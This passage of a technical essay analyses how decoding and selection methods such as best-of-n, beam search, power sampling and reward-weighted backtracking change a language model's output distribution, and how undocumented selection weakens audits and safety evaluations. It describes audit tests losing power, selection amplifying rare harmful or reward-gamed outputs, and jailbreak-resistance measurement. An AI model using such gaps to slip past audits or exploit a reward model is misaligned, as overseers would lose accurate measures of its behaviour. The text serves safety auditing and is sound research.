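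This design makes the method almost unable to detect selection. Beam search outputs are less surprising than samples, so the temperature adjustment would treat them as output from a low-temperature decoder. A best-of-n output is an ordinary output of the right model, so it will seldom score above 3 unless the selection favours surprising text.

The same experiments suggest how undocumented decoding makes auditing harder. When the older tests had to tolerate the same 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, both the rank-based test and an adapted version of the test from Gao and colleagues had zero power against 10% substitution at 200 requests. This comparison comes from the paper that proposes the rival method. An auditor who must accept any unexplained decoder as honest has to allow a wide margin, so real changes can go undetected.

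### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* defines gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation when the model answers rather than when it trains. OpenAI uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 Pro. The phrase could describe voting, best-of-n, tree search or a model that merges several drafts, and these methods have very different limits on the density ratio. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's evaluations doesn't give the number of candidates or the selection rule for Pro. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra would also have a Pro version for paid tiers.

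OpenAI has been more specific about one newer mode. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for that model family, the "ultra" setting coordinates four agents in parallel by default, and the company also tested it with 16. The related feature for developers runs several agents and synthesizes their work. If a model reads four reports and writes a new answer, the answer isn't one of four samples, so the limit of $n$ doesn't apply and an auditor can't use the number four to calculate a bound. The launch page also lists GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but without a comparable number.

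Google's counterpart is Deep Think, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional inference-time setting for complex problems. Willison, in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, quotes Google's explanation that Gemini generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them. The explanation omits the number of ideas and the rule for choosing among them. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* likens the approach to self-consistency and tree of thoughts, with added reinforcement learning.

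The table covers what the companies included in these descriptions.

| Mode | Parallel attempts | How one answer emerges | Tests reported for the mode itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Not given | Not given | Safety evaluations not rerun |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Not given | Not given | A few capability tests |
| GPT-5.6 ultra | 4 by default | Coordination between agents, no rule given | Capability benchmarks, one of them in cybersecurity |
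| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "Many" | Revision or combination, no rule given | Content safety, tone and refusals |

Google tested the mode that users receive. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* reports that Deep Think had better content safety than Gemini 2.5 Pro but refused harmless requests more often. The added reinforcement learning may account for part of that difference.

OpenAI has mostly tested models without parallel compute and treated the results as a stand-in for the versions that use it. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that GPT-5.4 Pro came out with no system card and, as far as its authors know, no safety evaluations, and that this gap goes back at least to o3-pro. A reply quotes OpenAI's explanation that it did not rerun its tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies".

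For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI kept this as the general rule but ran separate tests where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. The gain from parallel compute, 6.94 points, was about five times the 1.35-point gain from the new model. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the experts when refusals didn't count as successes. OpenAI skipped a set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it.

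Those tests measure what Pro can do, but not how often it replies harmfully. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. If Pro chose each reply from 16 samples, its rate could be anywhere from near zero to 0.9%, depending on what the selection rule favours. The real number of samples isn't public, so 16 is a guess.

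According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, where the vast majority of usage happens, and capability assessments at maximum effort. Testing safety at the lowest settings is a reasonable way to estimate harm in typical use, but anyone judging the safety of the modes that use the most computation has to rely on results from those that use the least.

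Developers already routinely disclose whether outputs were selected when selection affects a benchmark score. Google's model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* states that, unless otherwise indicated, the model's scores come from single attempts with no majority voting or parallel compute.

### Selection on top of selection

Users also select outputs. If a service returns the best of 16 samples, and a user asks five times and keeps the reply they like best, the final text is one of 80 samples. The density ratio is therefore at most 80, so a one-in-a-million event can become as common as one in 12,500. The ratio gets close to 80 when the user and the decoder rank replies by the same score, because the best of the five replies is then the best of all 80 samples.

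Layers of selection can also work against each other. A user who wants answer B from the toy model and asks five times has a 92% chance of getting it at least once if the service samples each answer independently. If the service instead takes a vote of 25 samples for each answer, the chance falls to 57%.

Thousands of times a day, a software pipeline can do what this user does, for example by generating five versions of a program and keeping the one that passes the most tests. If the service picks each version from 16 candidates, the limit for one such step is $5 \times 16$, or 80, and the limit for a job with three such steps in a row is $80^3$, or 512,000.

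The provider knows about the 16 and the customer knows about the five, so neither alone can calculate the 80. An auditor who assumes that the customer's choice is the only selection would put the ceiling for the one-in-a-million event at one in 200,000, which is 16 times too low. If the service uses beam search, there is no fixed ceiling.

OpenAI measures one form of repeated selection by users. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) by number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts would be about 1.6%. The attackers in this test adapt to earlier replies, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than this calculation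 assumes.

### What a log would need

To work out how far selection moved an output, an auditor needs four things from the provider.

| Item | What it includes | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Number of candidates, or the number per step and the number of steps | Calculate the limit on the density ratio |
| Rule | Likelihood, agreement or score, with the scorer's version and the treatment of ties | Work out which outputs gain and which lose |
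| Candidates | Text of the losers as well as the winner | Compare what the model wrote with what users received |
| Scores | Votes, ratings or log-probabilities for each candidate | Check that the decoder followed the rule, and how close the result was |

The budget is the easiest item to provide, and an auditor can compute the bound from it alone when the method returns one of its own samples. For beam search, the auditor needs the log-probability of the returned output instead.

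An auditor can measure the effect of selection from a log that includes the losing candidates, because under best-of-n or voting, all the candidates together are independent samples from the model. For example, a log might contain 100,000 replies, each the best of 16. If 160 of the 1.6 million candidates contain instructions for some crime, the model produces them at a rate of one in 10,000. If 80 of the winners contain them, users receive them at a rate of one in 1,250, so selection has made them eight times as likely. The auditor gets both rates without querying the model or having a copy of it. This doesn't work for tree search, where most of the discarded text consists of unfinished outputs, so the auditor would also need fresh independent samples for comparison.

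A log is reliable only if the provider keeps it honestly, but an auditor with access to the model could rerun some of the logged prompts with the same random seeds and see whether the same candidates appear.

### Reasons to keep candidates hidden

Publishing discarded candidates could do harm, because decoders often discard candidates for being bad. If a service drafts 16 replies to a question about explosives and returns the one that a safety scorer rates as harmless, a public log would reveal the text that the service withheld. Other discarded drafts contain errors or invented accusations against real people. Readers could also easily mistake a discarded draft for something the company endorses.

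Logging also costs money. Keeping all the rejected candidates from best-of-16 multiplies the stored text by about 16, but keeping them for a random 1% of replies adds only about 15%.

Providers also have trade secrets to protect. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* argues that organizations will invest significant resources in finding the best decoding strategy. Scores are especially sensitive, because with a large log of candidates and their scores, a competitor could train a copy of the scorer and an attacker could learn what the scorer overrates.

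These objections are strong against publishing candidates and scores, but weaker against showing them to an auditor in confidence. They hardly apply to disclosing the number of candidates and the general type of rule. A provider could reply that disclosure is unnecessary if it tests the finished product with selection switched on, as Google did with Deep Think. Such testing works for behaviour common enough to turn up in a test, but a one-in-a-million event would take hundreds of thousands of queries. If independent evidence shows how rare the event is without selection, an auditor who knows the number of candidates can immediately calculate an upper limit on how often it can occur with selection.

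## Can a decoder search and still sample from a stated distribution?

In principle, a decoder can compare and discard any number of drafts and still sample from a distribution that its designer specified in advance. In beam search, best-of-n and tree search, the designer instead specifies a procedure, which determines the output distribution. When the target distribution is stated, search is only a way to sample from it, so anyone who knows the formula can work out how the decoder should change the odds of each output.

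### Rejecting drafts without changing the distribution

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model and is designed to sample from that model's own distribution. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. If the small model gave a drafted token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the decoder accepts the token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens with $p>q$, in proportion to $p-q$.

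Suppose the large model is the toy model, which gives 60% to A's first token and 40% to B's, and the small model drafts these tokens 80% and 20% of the time. The decoder accepts a draft of A with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$, so it outputs A $0.8\times0.75=60\%$ of the time. It always accepts a draft of B and replaces every rejected A with B, so it outputs B $20\%+20\%=40\%$ of the time. The decoder rejects a fifth of its drafts but still outputs each token as often as the large model would, so every density ratio is 1.

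### Sharpening whole outputs

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, chose a target that favours outputs the model already finds probable. Their power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is independent sampling, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of returning the mode approaches 1. In the toy model at $\alpha=2$, each of the six wordings of A gets a weight of $0.1^2=0.01$, for a total of 0.06, while B gets $0.4^2=0.16$, so the power distribution returns B 73% of the time. Temperature ½ instead squares the first-token probabilities, giving weights of 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, and returns A 69% of the time.

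Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact relation between the two. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is proportional to

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(x_t),\qquad \zeta(x_t)=\sum_{\text{continuations }c}p(c\mid x_{\le t})^\alpha$$

Temperature sampling includes the first factor but not ζ, which is large when a few continuations hold most of the probability. A's first token has six equally likely continuations, so $\zeta=6\times(1/6)^2=1/6$. B's first token has only one, so $\zeta=1$. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/6 recovers the 0.06.

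This factor makes power sampling look ahead, as beam search does, and can have the same side effects. In the made-up model with 10,000 harmless replies and one stock threat, the threat gets a large advantage because its probability is concentrated in a single wording.

| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat under the power distribution | 1% | 50.5% | 99.99% |
| Threat at temperature 1/α | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

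The power distribution also raises the probability of self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, where the model gives failure and survival equal probability, the power distribution gives forecasts of failure a probability of at least 80% at $\alpha=2$ and at least 98% at $\alpha=4$. A perfect sampler would forecast failure at these rates, since they are properties of the target distribution.

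### How to draw from the power distribution

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible output, so a decoder can't compute $p_\alpha(x)$ directly. It can compare two outputs, however, because the sum cancels. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s statistical physics that needs only such comparisons:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in everything written so far, keep the text before it, and rewrite the rest up to the end of the block.
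3. Replace the current text $x$ by the rewritten text $x'$ with the probability below, and otherwise keep $x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block and start again.

$$\min\left\{1,\frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Including this probability prevents the decoder from favouring texts just because it proposes them often.

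If the decoder in the toy model proposes a fresh sample from the model at each step, the fraction for a move from a wording of A to B at $\alpha=2$ is $(0.16\times0.1)/(0.01\times0.4)=4$, so the decoder always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move a quarter of the time. If it starts from an ordinary sample, the chance that its current output is B rises from 40% to 58% after one step, 66% after two and 72% after five, and approaches 73%. Real outputs can need far more steps, and for some targets the number grows exponentially with length.

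Karan and Du tested the method at $\alpha=4$ on small open models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The last row shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
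| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning without any training or outside score. But low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500, and the lead over reinforcement learning on HumanEval is six problems. The much larger HumanEval gap with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, 73.2% for power sampling against 13.4% for reinforcement learning, overstates the method's advantage. The untuned model scored 21.3%, so the training had evidently gone badly.

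Repeated power samples also stayed varied. With many samples per problem on MATH-500, power sampling was as likely as the original model to produce at least one correct answer, whereas the reinforcement-learning model's chance of doing so tapered off.

The method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens. This ratio grows in proportion to answer length, so an answer ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at that length.

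### Faster samplers and hidden biases

Much of the computation goes to rewriting from unhelpful places. If the first line of a proof sets up induction, a random cut will usually fall later, and the rewrite will change only details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same main title as Karan and Du's paper), cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. When they rewrote solutions from such places, 63% of the final answers were distinct on average, compared with 47% from places with little or no rise. They also adjusted the acceptance rule to account for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target distribution stays the same.

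With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their sampler scored 79.0% on MATH-500, against 73.1% for random cuts, and the two scored practically the same on HumanEval. In their averages over eight runs, the original method, power sampling with random cuts, beat low temperature by 2 to 5 points on MATH-500 for all five models, but scored slightly below it on GPQA for four of the five.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites near uncertain tokens, skips blocks that contain none, and considers several rewrites at once. Its sampler ran up to 12.6 times as fast as ordinary power sampling. Guo and colleagues leave out the adjustment for uneven cuts and describe the result as an approximation. To test how much this matters, they compared the average log-likelihood of the new sampler's outputs with that of ordinary power sampling. There was no detectable difference when rewriting stayed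 within the current block, but the new sampler's outputs were more probable when rewriting could reach further back. Either the new sampler had overshot the target or ordinary power sampling had not yet reached it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Ji and colleagues avoid the rewriting. For each of the most probable next tokens, their decoder samples a few continuations, uses them to estimate ζ, and draws the token accordingly. They report less than a tenth of the delay of Metropolis–Hastings. The estimated probabilities are slightly biased because they are ratios of noisy averages, but the bias shrinks as the decoder samples more continuations.

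Sequential Monte Carlo instead develops many partial outputs side by side, as beam search does. The decoder extends each one and weights it by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the sampling procedure. From time to time, it chooses at random which partial outputs to keep, tending to copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones. At the end, it draws one output with probability proportional to its weight.

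Sampling more candidates brings the decoder closer to the stated distribution. Suppose it samples a few complete outputs from the toy model and picks one with probability proportional to $p(x)^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=2$, it returns B 40% of the time with one candidate, 54% with two and 69% with eight, approaching 73% as the number of candidates grows. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, sequential Monte Carlo scored 78.9% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, level with their own sampler.

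More computing time doesn't help if the program samples from the wrong distribution. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an error in earlier implementations of power sampling, including Karan and Du's. These implementations rewrite a text only up to its current length, so if one rewrite shortens the text, later rewrites can't lengthen it again.

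In their example, a model ends its output with probability ½ at each token and can write at most two tokens. At $\alpha=2$, the target distribution ends at once two thirds of the time and otherwise writes two tokens. The faulty sampler eventually gets stuck at one token, and half of its outputs are then unfinished texts that should never appear. Letting every rewrite run to the full length limit fixes this. Theodoropoulos and colleagues also run several samplers at different values of α and let them exchange texts. A less sharpened sampler can then find a new line of reasoning and pass it to a sharper one.

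### Sharpening answers instead of outputs

The power distribution treats two derivations of the same answer as rivals. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, first add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to an answer $a$, and then sharpen the totals:

$$m(a)=\sum_{z}p(z,a),\qquad p_\alpha(a)=\frac{m(a)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'}m(a')^\alpha}$$

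where $z$ is a reasoning trace. If A's six wordings count as six traces, then at $\alpha=2$ A has a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$ and B $0.4^2=0.16$, so A comes out 69% of the time. (Temperature ½ gives the same figure only because the first token settles the answer in the toy model.)

When α is a whole number, a decoder can do both kinds of sharpening by drawing α outputs independently, returning the result if they all agree, and starting again if they don't. This produces the power distribution if agreement means identical text, and marginal sharpening if it means the same answer. Marginal sharpening is therefore a soft form of majority voting, and as α grows it approaches always returning the most common answer. It also makes rare answers rarer when they compete with one common answer. At $\alpha=2$, if two answers have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the second falls to about 0.01%.

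Waiting for unanimous samples would take too long, so Arzhantsev and colleagues use an approximation. Their decoder samples α reasoning traces and then generates one answer. At each step, it multiplies the next-token probabilities that the model gives after each trace, which favours tokens that all the traces support. It can also average over several groups of traces to improve accuracy. The approximation ignores how well the traces will agree on the rest of the answer.

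The table compares results for Qwen3-8B. The vote and marginal sharpening both used 32 traces. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming problems.

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority voting | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

Voting did slightly better than marginal sharpening in mathematics, where a program can recognize equal answers, and worse on code. Marginal sharpening was also much faster than power sampling. With the smaller Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it took 3 minutes on a programming problem, while power sampling took 115.

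The formula adds up the probabilities of different reasoning that leads to the same answer, but not those of different wordings of the final answer, so two programs that differ only in a variable name count as different answers. If the harmless replies and the stock threat are all final answers, marginal sharpening gives the threat a probability of 50.5% at $\alpha=2$, just as the power distribution does. Voting's protection against rare answers therefore again depends on grouping equivalent answers.

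### Backtracking when the value model errs

A designer may want to favour outputs with a high reward instead of a high likelihood. Rohatgi and colleagues write such a target as $p(x)\,w(x)$, rescaled to add up to 1, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability of $x$ and the weight $w(x)$ depends on the reward. The usual choice is $w(x)=e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which gives the distribution that maximizes the average reward $r$ minus β times the KL divergence from the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target, so a decoder that samples from this distribution gets the intended effect of the training without changing the model.

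Sampling step by step with a value model lets small errors add up over a long output. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk on the tree of partial outputs, which can also delete what it has written. From a partial output $y$, the walk stays put half of the time, and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to these weights:

- go back one step: $\hat V(y)$
- add the step $v$: $p(v\mid y)\,\hat V(yv)$

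Here $\hat V$ is the value model's estimate of the average weight of the outputs that continue from a given partial text, and $yv$ is the text $y$ with the new step $v$ added. A complete output gets its exact weight $w(x)$, and the only move from it is to remove its last step.

Suppose the designer wants B to count double, so $w=2$ for B and 1 for each wording of A. B then has probability $0.8/1.4=57\%$ under the target. Suppose also that the value model wrongly rates the opening of A at 2, the same as the opening of B.

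| Decoder | Frequency of B |
|---|---|
| Target | 57% |
| Step-by-step sampling, no backtracking | 40% |
| Random walk, stopped at the first complete output | 50% |
| Random walk, run for a long time | 57% |

After A's opening, the walk goes back in two thirds of its moves, because going back has a weight of 2 and the six wordings of A have a combined weight of 1. Going back outweighs them because every continuation has a lower value than the value model predicted at the opening.

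Given enough time, the walk samples from the stated distribution despite any errors in $\hat V$ that leave the tree connected. In the long run, it crosses the link between a partial output and a longer version $y$ equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to $p(y)\hat V(y)$. A complete output $x$ has only one link, and its weight is exact, so the walk visits $x$ in proportion to $p(x)w(x)$. Errors in the middle of the tree affect only how long the walk spends on unfinished text and how quickly it approaches its long-run distribution.

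Rohatgi and colleagues guarantee a running time by assuming that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and that the decoder has the exact final reward. The number of steps then grows with the square of the output's length. The decoder reruns the walk if it stops on unfinished text, so the total time grows with the cube of the length. They note that a modified walk would reduce the total time to the square.

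A second theorem doesn't need the exact reward, only estimates that are accurate on average in a particular sense. It limits how much rarer than intended most outputs typical of the target can be. For 100 steps and nearly perfect estimates, 90% of what the target would produce has at least 1/48,000 of its intended probability. A safety argument needs an upper limit on how common a harmful output can become, which this theorem doesn't provide.

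In their experiments, they stopped the walk at the first complete output to save time, which can bias the results, as it does in the toy model. The walk still matched the target better than step-by-step sampling on strings made from three letters, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer. They also had Qwen2.5-0.5B write test cases for Python code. The error in the length distribution was 70 with backtracking and 92 without it, while the share of distinct outputs was about 37% either way. The improvements mostly required more computation, and these tasks are far simpler than a conversation with a chat model.

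### How much safety a stated target buys

Backtracking corrects errors in the estimated values of partial outputs, but not errors in the final reward. If the reward is wrong, even a perfect sampler draws from the wrong distribution. The designer can still limit the damage in advance, as with a quantilizer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ differ by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the target distribution makes no output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the base model. With $\beta=0.5$ this cap is about 7.4, regardless of the reward model's errors or the output's length.

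Outputs with the confident but worthless "check" described earlier make up 1% of the model's outputs. Suppose the reward model gives them 1 and everything else 0. At $\beta=0.5$ their share rises to 7%, compared with 99% under best-of-512. But at $\beta=0.1$ the cap is about 22,000, and they make up 99.6% of the target distribution. A badly chosen target, even a stated one, can therefore distort the imitated distribution as much as any search in common use.

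Power sampling has no such cap, because it uses log-likelihood in place of the reward, and log-likelihood has no fixed range. The sampler's largest density ratio can approach that of a decoder that always returns the mode.

These caps apply to the target, and a decoder that stops early only approximates it. If the two distributions differ by at most δ in total variation distance (the amount of probability in the wrong place), an event with probability ε under the model has a probability of at most

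$$C\varepsilon+\delta$$

under the decoder, where $C$ is the cap. With a cap of 7.4, a one-in-a-million event can occur at most 7.4 times in a million under the target. An error of 1% sounds small, but it raises that ceiling to just over 1%, more than a thousand times as high.

Under the first theorem on backtracking, the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so reducing the error $\delta$ from 1% to one in ten million takes about 3.5 times as many steps. Nobody has a comparable bound for power sampling on real models. The tests so far measure accuracy, likelihood and variety, and a sampler could pass all of them while producing a one-in-a-million output a thousand times too often.
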